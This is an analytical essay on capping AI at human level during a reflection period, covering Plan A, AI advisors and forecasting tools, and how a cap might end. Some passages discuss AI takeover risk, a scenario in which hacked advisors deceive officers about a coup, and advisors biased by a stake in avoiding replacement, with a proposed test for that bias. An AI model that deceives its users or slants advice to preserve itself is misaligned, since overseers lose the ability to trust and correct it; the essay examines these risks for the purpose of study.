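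Some participants in that discussion would rather have the weights, because many tests for hidden aims require them. Plan A would ban new open-weight models, because stripping the safeguards from a finished model takes much less computing power than training one from published code. The ban would hurt outside researchers. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), the former White House adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Publishing code without weights would let people inspect AI but leave them dependent on companies to run it.

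The second measure would spread computing power. The US and China together had about 90 percent of the world's total in late 2025, and in Plan A their share would fall to 55 percent by 2040. If the deal collapsed and both governments destroyed the new data centres, almost all of this gain would be lost, because the two countries would own 88 percent of the remaining chips.

Other countries could also have many chips but little say over the rules. 1a3orn, a blogger who criticised the plan, doubts that smaller democracies would have much influence, because China would object to arrangements in which they could outvote it. A commenter objected more generally that every plan for sharing power has a close variant in which those who carry it out keep the power, and that they would always prefer the variant. Kokotajlo accepted that this technology concentrates power by default, but replied that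 there are degrees. He considers control by several governments, some of them democratic, much less bad than control by a single dictator.

The commenter's objection could be made against any constitution, and some constitutions do restrain the people in power. Constitutions work best when rivals want to restrain each other. The US and China would have that motive when inspecting each other's data centres, but neither would gain much by protecting smaller countries or the other's citizens. A cartel of two states is therefore a serious possibility even if both keep to the deal.

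Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A moves control from companies to the state, which has caused worse horrors than commerce has. He thinks the plan's inspections would detect a country that broke the deal but would not stop a government from abusing its new powers. The AI Futures Project replied that a US president can already take control of a company under the Defense Production Act or block its models with export controls, and that Plan A would let the public see more of what the government does. This reply understates the change because, as a commenter pointed out, a president who uses those powers today loses political support and may be blocked in court, whereas government inspection would be routine under Plan A.

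Ramez Naam thinks the plan violates at least the spirit of the constitutional protections for speech and against searches. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* partly answers this worry by noting that the rules mainly concern specialised chips, such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, so nobody would need a licence for a phone.

But 1a3orn points out that governments could also use the monitoring equipment to read people's conversations with AI as plain text. Plan A would let companies delete some customers' conversations immediately, but only on computers equivalent to 100,000 H100s worldwide. Computers equivalent to another 100 million H100s would offer a weaker form of privacy, and those equivalent to 100 billion would offer none. Full privacy would thus cover about a millionth of the total. Governments could also drop the privacy rules without breaking the rest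 of the deal. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete halt. If he is right about the first point, governments should allow far more private computing than the plan does.

The third measure is the citizens' dividend, which the government would fund by selling permits for computing power. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

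A dividend replaces workers' wages but not their power to strike. It might also make governments less accountable. Forethought compares AI revenue to oil revenue, which often frees governments from having to please taxpayers. A government funded by computing permits would need neither its citizens' labour nor their taxes, and its legislature could cut the dividend. People could still vote, but rulers would lose an important reason to respect their votes.

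Richard Ngo's critique does not make the cartel objection, but he would like the handover of final decisions to AI to happen more slowly than it does in Plan A. Plan A also favors a slower handover. Before the handover, people could still change who controlled the AIs. After it, any unfairness in how the AIs divided power might be much harder to correct.

### Advisors compared with a workforce

A cap that allowed AI only to advise would keep more of the old protections than Plan A.

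| | AI only advises | AI does most work |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries out orders | Mostly people, who can refuse | Mostly AI, which may obey one person |
| Where governments get revenue | Largely from people's work | Largely from AI and computing permits |
| Computing power needed | Enough to answer questions | Enough to run much of the economy |
| Who could abuse it | Whoever controls a dominant advisor | Whoever controls the workforce |
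| What poorer countries gain | Expert advice | Expert advice, cheap goods and a share of the wealth |

The first row matters most, because soldiers and officials could still refuse illegal orders. An advisor might help plotters plan better, but they would still need to recruit people to carry out the plot.

AI advisors could still help them recruit. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers in a country's armed forces rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few senior officers hack it and make it tell the others that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, so the others may give in without a fight. Even an entirely human army is vulnerable to this if its officers rely on the same AI. Armed forces that used several independent advisors would be harder to deceive.

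Keeping AI in an advisory role would also be difficult inside a ministry. An official who approves 500 AI recommendations a day without reading them is a poor check on anyone. Inspectors would have to examine how often officials rejected advice and whether they had time to understand it. Governments would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors do this in a defence ministry.

The advisors-only version would also leave existing inequalities largely as they are. Plan A at least promises new wealth to people and countries with little power now. A poor country might reasonably prefer Plan A to a fairer system that offered only advice, even if it had little say in how Plan A worked.

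### When a cap would disperse power

A cap is likely to spread power if it covers training and internal use as well as release, and if governments and armed forces have to obey it. Any exemption for research should be narrow, temporary, and subject to the consent of several bodies that do not answer to the same person. Several companies in several countries should be able to offer AI at the capped level, because access to equally capable AI does little to spread power if everyone depends on one supplier.

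People would also have to keep the jobs in which refusing an order matters most, such as jobs in the army, the police, the courts and electoral bodies. Where armed forces do use AI, Forethought recommends that they buy it from several independent suppliers and ensure nobody can command enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants AI to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into an AI system.

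A determined leader could try to abolish these rules, but many people who seize power are opportunists, so it helps to deny them the opportunity. Leaders also have more reason to accept such limits while none of them knows who would be in a position to take over. A cap could give them time to agree, but they would have to do so before AI replaced the people who could hold them to the agreement.

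## What would human-level advisors add that tools do not?

The case for allowing human-level AI during a reflection period depends on people needing more help than tools can give. But specialised forecasting tools now do about as well as professional forecasters, and a tool trained only to find common ground writes statements that people tend to prefer to those of human mediators. General advisors should add most where people do not know which question to ask and where the question is about values, but those are also the areas with the least evidence that their help is good.

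### The case for tools

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get what they want from advanced AI without building a single general agent. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. One service might translate documents, another design circuits and a third test the designs. Some would develop new services. A government could use separate services to search records, make forecasts and draft reports, while people decided what to do with the results. Drexler's services could be superhuman at their tasks, so his proposal restricts the form AI takes more than its ability.

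In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed another design, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of false certainty. The system has no goals in the world and takes no actions. This is close to the question-answering system that Ord said he would prefer. But nobody has yet shown that such a system can match ordinary AI models across the questions a government would ask.

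Aguirre's programme is the broadest. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, because human physicists could do more with powerful tools. He concedes that this would delay some medical cures, which he considers a real drawback. When tools act autonomously, he wants their makers to state the probability of failure and justify the number, as engineers do for aircraft. Ideally, the justification would be a mathematical proof.

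However, Aguirre would also allow general "oracles" that only answer questions, and general systems at human level. Many of these would count as advisors. Ord has narrower tools in mind. In a reply to *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay discussed below, he says he would like people to have tools such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica. Supporters of "tool AI" may therefore disagree about whether to allow human-level advisors.

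### Finding facts

A bounded tool can do a lot of research if someone specifies exactly what to look for. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a program that finds new studies comparing people, AI and the two together, selects those that qualify, and adds their results to a running average, which now covers 420 papers. A similar program could track the evidence on whether alignment methods work, so people deliberating about superintelligence would not have to rely on a two-year-old review.

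A general advisor can work on questions that nobody has turned into a search procedure. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, reports that AI can now do much of the work that economists do. His example is a website by Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser. Among other things, Furman uses AI to read speeches by US central bank officials and score how strongly they favour higher interest rates.

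Harvard scholar Furman thinks AI can be more reliable than people when a second system checks its facts, according to the Taiwanese news report *人工智慧加速經濟學研究 哈佛學者弗曼：效能超越人類但仍需創意* (林, 2026). If he were back in the White House, he would choose AI over 20 human analysts, though he would still want people to deal with Congress and the press. He also finds AI less creative than the best researchers and worries about a flood of papers that are correct but shallow.

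This is one economist's judgement, and Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work had less favorable results, because the models had trouble picking out the key findings. For fact-finding, a general advisor mainly saves people the work of specifying each search, but someone still has to decide which facts matter.

### Forecasting

Some forecasting tools are narrow. The Czech central bank's machine-learning model predicts quarterly economic output with an average error of 0.22 percentage points, against 0.21 for the bank's economists, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026). But the model could not estimate the chance that two countries will sign a treaty, which requires reading the news and weighing different kinds of evidence. The programs that make such estimates, usually called bots, are general language models with extra software that guides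 their research.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared such bots with professional forecasters since 2024. It combines each side's forecasts into a team prediction and scores how far the bots are ahead or behind.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
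| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals won the last two rounds by margins that chance could easily explain. In the spring, they did better than the bots on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins (Wilson 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than a team of the best ten, so a government would do better to combine a few good forecasters than many mediocre ones.

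The change was fast enough to surprise people who follow it closely. In July, Scott Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best bots would score about 31 on another Metaculus scale, compared with 36 for top professionals, and would catch up in about six months. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and bots held five of the top ten places. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks it is close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his view.

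A second test, ForecastBench, gave a similar result. In July its operator, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance scores 50, and one who is always certain and always right scores 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

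AI forecasts are also much cheaper and faster. Alexander used one program to estimate the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of human superforecasters might have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. The program's estimate was 7 percent, a rival program's was 8.8 percent and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 percent, though this agreement does not show that they are right.

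People deciding about superintelligence would mostly need other kinds of forecast, such as what would happen if they permitted it. AI's record on these is much weaker. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. The experts he consulted think AI has since improved but still trails the top superforecasters.

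Even an accurate conditional forecast could be misleading. Suppose governments would permit superintelligence only after a breakthrough in alignment. A forecaster could then correctly say that catastrophe was unlikely if they permitted it, but this would not mean that permitting it today was safe. To separate the effect of permission from the circumstances that led to it, a forecaster has to consider each combination of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is impractical for human forecasters. At $8 each, forecasting all of them would cost about $8,200, which is cheap for a government. Nobody yet knows how accurate the result would be. The institute is testing the approach on a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

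Forecasts of AI progress have an especially poor record. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. In a Forethought essay on AI for epistemics, Lukas Finnveden points out that developers have no results to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead. They could find out which kinds of argument work well over a few months and hope that the same kinds work over decades. Or they could train a model only on data from before, say, 1996 and see how well it predicts the next 30 years.

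Forecasting may suffer little under a cap. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of predictions that superintelligence is near, expect that AI will never do much better than trained people at geopolitical questions, because much of what happens is unpredictable. A superintelligence would then be scarcely more useful than a capped forecaster. If they are wrong, bots should clearly outperform professional forecasters within a year or two, and lawmakers would have to decide whether the cap applied to forecasting too.

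### When does a tool become an advisor?

The program that answered Alexander's question about colds is a tool in the sense that it does one bounded job, but a minister who received the same service from a person would call that person an advisor. Within two minutes the program had started three helper programs and read 16 websites. It explained its reasoning, cited 212 sources and suggested what to ask next. It can also answer questions about treaties, elections and vaccines.

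Generality therefore does not separate tools from advisors very well, at least among the strongest tools. A rule that allowed only narrow systems would have to exclude most of the forecasting programs that now match professionals, because they are built on general models. Any lead that specialised forecasters have may also be short-lived, since Alexander estimates that ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind them.

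Autonomy is a better dividing line than generality, though it also comes in degrees. The forecasting program worked alone for five minutes, chose what to read and stopped. An advisor that ran for months, remembered every conversation and brought up subjects without being asked would have far more opportunity to pursue aims of its own. A rule could set how long a system may work between instructions, whether it may do anything besides read and write, and who may start a conversation. Inspectors could check these limits more easily than decide whether a system was "general".

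A general advisor still has more chances to steer a decision than a program that only provides forecasts. When someone consults the same system about facts, arguments and values, its errors or slant may affect every step. This is a good reason to separate the tasks, even if similar models carry them out. Aguirre recommends something like this when he proposes systems made of several components whose work people can monitor.

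### Comparing arguments

A bounded tool can check a proof, find a contradiction or show which claims an argument depends on. A general advisor can also explain the argument in simpler terms, reply to an objection and say what evidence would settle the matter. This should help people reach better conclusions, but studies show that people working with AI often benefit less than they could.

In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than either people or AI alone, whichever did better. *AutoAnalysis* finds the same pattern in a much larger set of studies. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70 percent of people without it if results follow a bell curve. In experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI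 scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone.

Whether people and AI do better together depends partly on which is stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the 2024 review, combinations outperformed both people and AI alone when the people were better, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them also tended to worsen performance on decisions and improve it on creative tasks such as writing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent for diagnostic reasoning, only slightly more than the 74 percent scored by doctors without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

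The 2024 review mostly covered older systems that sorted cases into categories, and its results varied enormously. It found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The newer average is slightly worse than the old figure of −0.23, but its margin of error (−0.52 to −0.18) includes that figure, so collaboration may not have become less effective.

These findings create a dilemma for a reflection period. The cap is supposed to let people check advice and overrule it. If an advisor is usually right, people who overrule it will often make the decision worse. But if they accept everything it recommends, they have no protection when it is wrong or has an aim of its own. A sensible compromise would be to let people choose the goals and question the factual analysis, but require them to give a reason before changing the analysis. That would probably reduce accuracy somewhat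 but preserve human control.

### Finding common ground

Deliberation can improve public decisions, but it can be slow. US officials consulted patients, doctors and the public about who should receive donated kidneys, and the process took 20 years to produce a widely praised formula with ten variables. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* to ask whether AI could help large groups reach agreement faster.

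Their main evidence comes from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system from 2024 that takes its name from a German philosopher of communication. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts several statements, perhaps 32, that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
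4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the winners to the group.
5. The members rank these statements and criticise the one they like best. The system writes a new set, and the members choose again.

A round on one question took about 15 minutes. More than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight than their size implied. Tests with parts of the system removed showed that the simulated vote did most to make the statements popular.

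This is strong evidence for bounded tools, because the system does one job without telling anyone what to think. But its designers must choose how to combine preferences, and that choice can decide the outcome. Suppose five people rate two statements out of ten. The first gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6, 6, 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, 37 against 29, and would win a vote by four to one. Under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, the second would win. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version of the system. In a debate about superintelligence, the fifth person may believe that everyone will die, so the choice of rule is a serious political question.

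Seeking agreement too eagerly is also a danger. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes the critic Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. A statement that 90 percent of people endorse may be popular because it leaves out what they disagree about.

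Newer systems try to overcome another limit, how much people can read and write. If 1,000 people each wrote 100 words, reading it all would take about seven hours. A mediator can summarise their opinions in seconds, but people must still return and respond as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

A representative of this kind needs to be much closer to a general advisor than the Habermas Machine is, because it has to understand a person well enough to predict how they would respond to an argument they have never heard. Such representatives could allow millions of people to take part, but people who receive only the result of the deliberation may learn nothing from it. Harford makes a similar point about forecasting. Planning exercises are useful partly because they make decision makers think together, and research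 by Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

### Noticing what everyone has missed

Tools are mostly limited to the questions people put to them. A program that groups opinions can show that two camps agree more than they thought, but it cannot easily introduce an argument that neither camp has made. A general advisor might notice, for example, that people debating the risks of superintelligence had overlooked what would happen to countries without it.

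Evidence for this ability is mixed. Furman thinks AI is still better at routine analysis than at original ideas, and the models in Epoch AI's test tended to reuse existing ones. But de Neufville changed his mind about AI forecasters partly because AI had begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which requires ideas that people have missed. Mathematicians can check such ideas, but it is much harder to tell whether a neglected political consideration is important or merely unusual.

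Finnveden's case for advisors depends on this kind of help. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because very few powerful people want a takeover but many may underestimate the danger. If they had accurate, well-calibrated beliefs about it, he would more than halve his estimated probability of a takeover. Advisors would thus be most valuable for warning people about a mistake they were about to make.

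He also suggests that developers could get this benefit with less risk by favouring skill at understanding the world, including forecasting, policy and philosophy, over skill at building new technology such as AI or weapons. The two kinds of skill overlap, but engineers get quick feedback on whether a machine works, while policy analysts must combine messy evidence from many fields and may never find out who was right. A cap could therefore be higher for understanding than for building. This would suit advisors, if anyone can train systems with such an uneven mix of skills.

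Plan A suggests that trusted AI forecasts could persuade voters and politicians to support better policies. Alexander, who helped write the plan, has doubts because many bad policies survive with almost no expert support, and he sees intelligent people repeat false claims that a chatbot could quickly correct. He thinks trust might grow over many years if AI made some very good predictions. But when he asked two AI forecasters about a US-China treaty to slow AI down, with verification of data centres, they put its chances at 1 and 2.2 percent. He did not give up on the treaty, and decided that the forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question. He may well be right, but voters could dismiss any unwelcome forecast in the same way.

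Finnveden thinks people may accept a method more readily before they know its results. Governments could agree on which advisors to use, and how to test them, before asking any of them about superintelligence.

### Questions with no answer key

The hardest questions are about what people should want. A tool can list the main theories of ethics or check whether an argument is valid, but an advisor can also explain what a moral principle would mean in practice and show that two people disagree because they believe different facts. Finnveden expects advisors could also predict which ways of deliberating would go wrong. But people can't check an advisor's views about justice against later events, the way they can check its election forecasts against the results.

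As a partial way around this, Alexander suggests that developers could find the method of reasoning that produces the best forecasts and let AI use it to form opinions on controversial subjects. This could work for the factual parts of a controversy, such as whether a policy would reduce crime. It would not show how much a society should value safety compared with freedom, because a good forecaster can have bad values.

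In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, argues that people have faults, beyond a lack of time or intelligence, that more thinking may not cure, even with help from AI. The phrase "long reflection" suggests instead that people mainly need to think more. They have no moral theory without serious problems, and they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy without realising it. They care a great deal about status, and in most places careful philosophy earns them little of it. They are also easy to mislead with flattery or with arguments that only sound plausible.

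People would have to judge an advisor's moral reasoning with the same judgement that needs correcting. They might choose the advisor whose conclusions they already liked, then become more confident because an intelligent machine agreed with them. An honest advisor could not solve this by telling them they were wrong, because they could not reliably distinguish it from a dishonest one. Tools have this problem too, and Dai counts Tool AI and Scientist AI among the partial solutions that people accept too readily.

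A commenter on the essay adds that the order in which people learn things may affect what they come to value. Someone who studies world history before philosophy may end up with different values from someone who studies philosophy first, and neither order is obviously correct. An advisor that chose what people read next could therefore shape their values without saying anything false or arguing for any conclusion.

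Dai hopes that humanity has somehow made progress on these faults over a very long time, and could continue to do so if nobody gained the power to stop it permanently. The same commenter attributes much of that progress to many people with different blind spots correcting one another. This process could weaken if a few AI systems produced most of the arguments. If moral progress works this way, a society would need many different advisors, and people would also need to discuss plenty of questions without them.

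Ord replied that he largely agrees and sees Dai's proposal as part of the long reflection. He is more optimistic, because people made great moral progress over the past three thousand years although few of them were free to think about moral questions. Ideally, he would allow thousands more years. He also said he meant the reflection to happen before superintelligence, and believes MacAskill did too.

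Other readers objected to Dai's diagnosis. One argued that philosophers cannot fit a neat theory to morality because it consists of rules that helped groups survive. The same reader argued that humanity's most urgent fault is its inability to cooperate on a large scale. Another asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe enough, suspected that the answer was "never", and called that a non-starter. A third thought people learn well enough by trial and error, as long as nobody makes an irreversible mistake.

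This last objection helps supporters of a cap the most, because it means advisors would only have to help people avoid one irreversible mistake, not make them wise. But people who disagree about values may also disagree about whether superintelligence would be a mistake, so Dai's problem partly remains.

### A citizens' assembly, with tools and with advisors

Suppose a country chooses 150 citizens by lot and asks them to recommend, over six weekends, whether to permit superintelligence.

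In the first version, the members have only bounded tools. A search program finds the source of any claim an expert makes. Before the members see any AI forecasts, they write down their own answers to 20 questions, such as whether a leading company will lose control of an AI system within two years. They then compare their answers with those of three forecasting programs and discuss the largest differences. They therefore benefit from making their own forecasts as well as from seeing the programs' forecasts.

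Near the end, each member writes 200 words, and a mediation program looks for common ground. It produces a statement that 80 percent of them support: "We should permit superintelligence once experts agree that it is safe." But the members have not settled which experts should decide or how safe is safe enough. A good human facilitator might notice this, but the program probably would not, because it was designed to find a statement that people would support.

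In the second version, each table also has a general advisor, which asks the members what they mean by "safe". One says a 99 percent chance of survival would be enough. The advisor points out that a 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, more than the roughly 60 million people who die worldwide each year. Another member replies that superintelligence might cure diseases, so people could also die because of the wait. The advisor asks how many years sooner those cures would come, then mentions that nobody has discussed people not yet born. Within an hour, the members find they agree about most of the facts but disagree about how much future generations matter.

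The conversation is much better than a vague statement with 80 percent support. But if the advisor had begun with the number of people who die of cancer during each year of delay, the members might have reached a different conclusion, even if everything it said was true. The organisers could test for this by having the advisor start with the risks at half the tables and the benefits at the other half. If the two halves reached very different conclusions, the order of the arguments would have influenced them more than it should.

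A government could run both versions at the same time with different citizens. A panel that did not know which assembly had advisors could judge how well the members of each understood the arguments and count the serious considerations each had missed, though this would not show which assembly had given the right answer. If the assembly with advisors did only slightly better, there would be much less reason to allow general human-level AI for the sake of deliberation.

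## When would the cap be lifted, and would stopping earlier be better?

A cap for a reflection period should last until people have decided what to do about superintelligence. But people who propose limits on AI have written much more about imposing them than lifting them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight international agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the agreement once its purpose had been achieved. Most only set out how a country may leave. Some critics would rather stop AI development now than wait for AI to reach the cap, because they expect a later stop to be harder.

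### Ways to end a cap

Finke imagines that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit the compute used to train any AI system. They could then raise the limit in steps or remove it. The table gives Finke's ratings of several possible triggers for either change. A trigger is accurate if it shows whether the danger has fallen.

| What would relax the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to each country |
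|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agreement has no exit clause | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| A country's withdrawal after an extraordinary event | Low | Low | High |
| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| The creation of a joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

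A fixed date is the simplest option, but companies could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models the day after the cap expired. Lobbyists would also know when to apply pressure, and the date might arrive before people had decided anything.

A safety test is the most accurate trigger for lifting the cap, but nobody knows what to test. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had lifted a cap after the first result would soon have found that it had acted too early. Mathematical proofs that an AI cannot do certain things would be more convincing, but many developers think such proofs are infeasible.

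A period without accidents would be weak evidence that lifting the cap is safe, since systems below the cap may behave well even if stronger ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident on purpose. One database lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, with 211 of them attributed to malicious actors.

Governments could instead raise the ceiling in steps, as Plan A does before its pause and as OpenAI's evolving limits might. Researchers would study each new level before the ceiling rose again. But people could reach superintelligence without having voted on it, because each step would look like a small technical adjustment.

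A cap can also end because a country withdraws. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many of the remaining members still do not accept that it has left. Forethought warns that if a cap on AI collapsed in this way, the chips that had accumulated during the cap could make the next race much faster.

### A five-year term

Since nobody can yet write a good safety test, Finke recommends a five-year agreement during which a new international body works out the conditions for relaxing it. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the loss of the ozone layer before committing to specific measures. Because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer, Finke's agreement would impose restrictions from the start, before the conditions for relaxing them are settled.

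The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society and AI that escapes human control. If governments could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave earlier after an extraordinary event by giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, the members would have time to stay ahead.

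Under Finke's rule, extending the agreement takes a joint decision, so a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition and every extension. Suppose NATO's 32 members and China all had to consent, and each was 95 percent likely to do so, independently of the others. They would all agree about 18 percent of the time, and the cap would end in the other 82 percent of cases. If the cap continued by default instead, it would stay in place in those cases too, perhaps long after it had become pointless.

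Continuing the cap by default seems safer, since people may be unable to undo a decision to lift it. But it would give frustrated governments a motive to cheat or withdraw. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of countries could be enough, which would make deadlock less likely under either rule.

A reflection period of five to seven years might be long enough to find out whether inspections work and what a safety test should contain, but it is hardly long enough for billions of people to decide what they want from superintelligence.

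### Plan A's handover

Plan A would end its pause by giving some powers of government to AI. Once people were very confident that the AIs were aligned, around 2040 in the scenario, they would hand over what Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but if one of them tried to launch nuclear missiles during a coup, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

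Alexander supports this step because he thinks the main dangers of going slowly, such as war or a broken treaty, come from people. AIs that could block the worst human decisions would make it much safer to wait. Whether to build superintelligence then becomes a separate decision with a higher standard of proof, because methods that make expert-level AIs trustworthy may not work on far more capable ones.

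According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely past 2040 if alignment remains unsolved. Kokotajlo is not sure that a decade would be enough to solve alignment, and thinks it probably would not be if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps start again with a different design.

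Being allowed to wait is of little use if the deal collapses first. One of the plan's authors estimates a 35 to 40 percent chance that the deal will dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. If the risk stayed constant at the middle of that range, the deal would have about a 39 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 15 percent chance of lasting 20. The group estimates a 50 percent chance of failure by 2040, which is slightly more hopeful and implies that it expects the risk to fall over time.

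Peter McCluskey's review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, discusses a scenario in which lie detectors eventually work on both people and AIs, so a leader who refuses to take a test needs a good excuse. McCluskey gives this about a 70 percent chance of happening in time. He also notes that an AI that wrongly believes it is aligned would pass. Trusting such an AI would be dangerous just before giving AIs control of nuclear weapons.

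Lie detection would show only whether AIs were honest, and people would also need to know whether their judgement was good. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* says that AIs that people defer to should reason well even with little or no feedback, and should be both aligned and competent at messy, philosophical work that is hard to check. These are the abilities people have the fewest tests for. Redwood Research regards a rushed handover as hugely risky, so a cap would help if it gave people years to watch the same systems at work.

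For a reflection period, though, a handover might come too early even if the AIs deserved the trust, because people could end their deliberation by asking the AIs to settle whatever questions remained. McCluskey remarks that the plan seems carefully worded to avoid calling the handover wise.

### Who should decide, and should advisors have a say?

Deciding whether superintelligence is safe is partly a job for experts. Governments could, for example, ask a council of experts whether human extinction within 25 years would be less likely with the cap than without it. Finke expects some governments to dispute the answer, because they may care more about unemployment than the experts do, or be willing to take more risk.

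People might believe that superintelligence is safe and still prefer to live without it. Finke's conditions do not include public consent, and Plan A does not require a public vote. Lifting a cap meant to protect deliberation should require both a finding that superintelligence would be safe and a decision, by legislatures or referendums, that people want it. Two votes a year apart would be better than one. In Hackenburg's experiments, most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation with an AI faded within five to ten months, so a delay would give some protection against a last-minute campaign, but much less against AI advisors that people consulted every day.

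Those advisors might recommend keeping the cap. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* compares them to a ship's navigation system that, if good enough, would warn the crew in time of a waterfall ahead, which represents an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. The essay quotes Wei Dai, who thinks AIs with enough strategic skill may realise they are too poor at alignment or philosophy to build more capable AI safely, and may then help people arrange a pause. This is a hopeful argument for a human-level cap in particular, because it relies on AIs that are powerful but not superhuman, and at least roughly aligned.

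However, the advisors would have a stake in the decision. David Manheim, whom the essay also quotes, points out that an AI that builds a better AI is creating its replacement rather than improving itself, and that its company will discard it once the new model is ready. An advisor that wanted to avoid this would have a selfish reason to recommend the cap. Its developer would have the opposite interest, and could train the advisor to stop expressing concerns about AI development. People could not tell from the advice alone which of these influences had shaped it.

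Evaluators could test whether an AI advisor's own interests, or its developer's, bias its advice on lifting the cap. They could tell some copies of the advisor that they would be retired if the cap were lifted, tell others that they would keep running, and compare their advice. They could also compare advisors built by companies that would profit from lifting the cap with those built by a public body that would not. An advisor might recognise such a test, but a large difference in the advice would be a clear warning of bias.

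Even honest advisors might fail to produce a pause if different groups trusted different ones. Some groups would heed a warning while others raced ahead, giving the cautious groups a reason to race too. The essay suggests using structured debates and better scientific institutions to reconcile the competing advice. A reader argued that this advice also requires skill at philosophy and long-term strategy, where AI gets little feedback, and that improving those skills might mean making AI more capable in general.

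For these reasons, advisors should give evidence about their successors but have no vote or veto. A vote would be unworkable anyway, because whoever could run the most copies would win.

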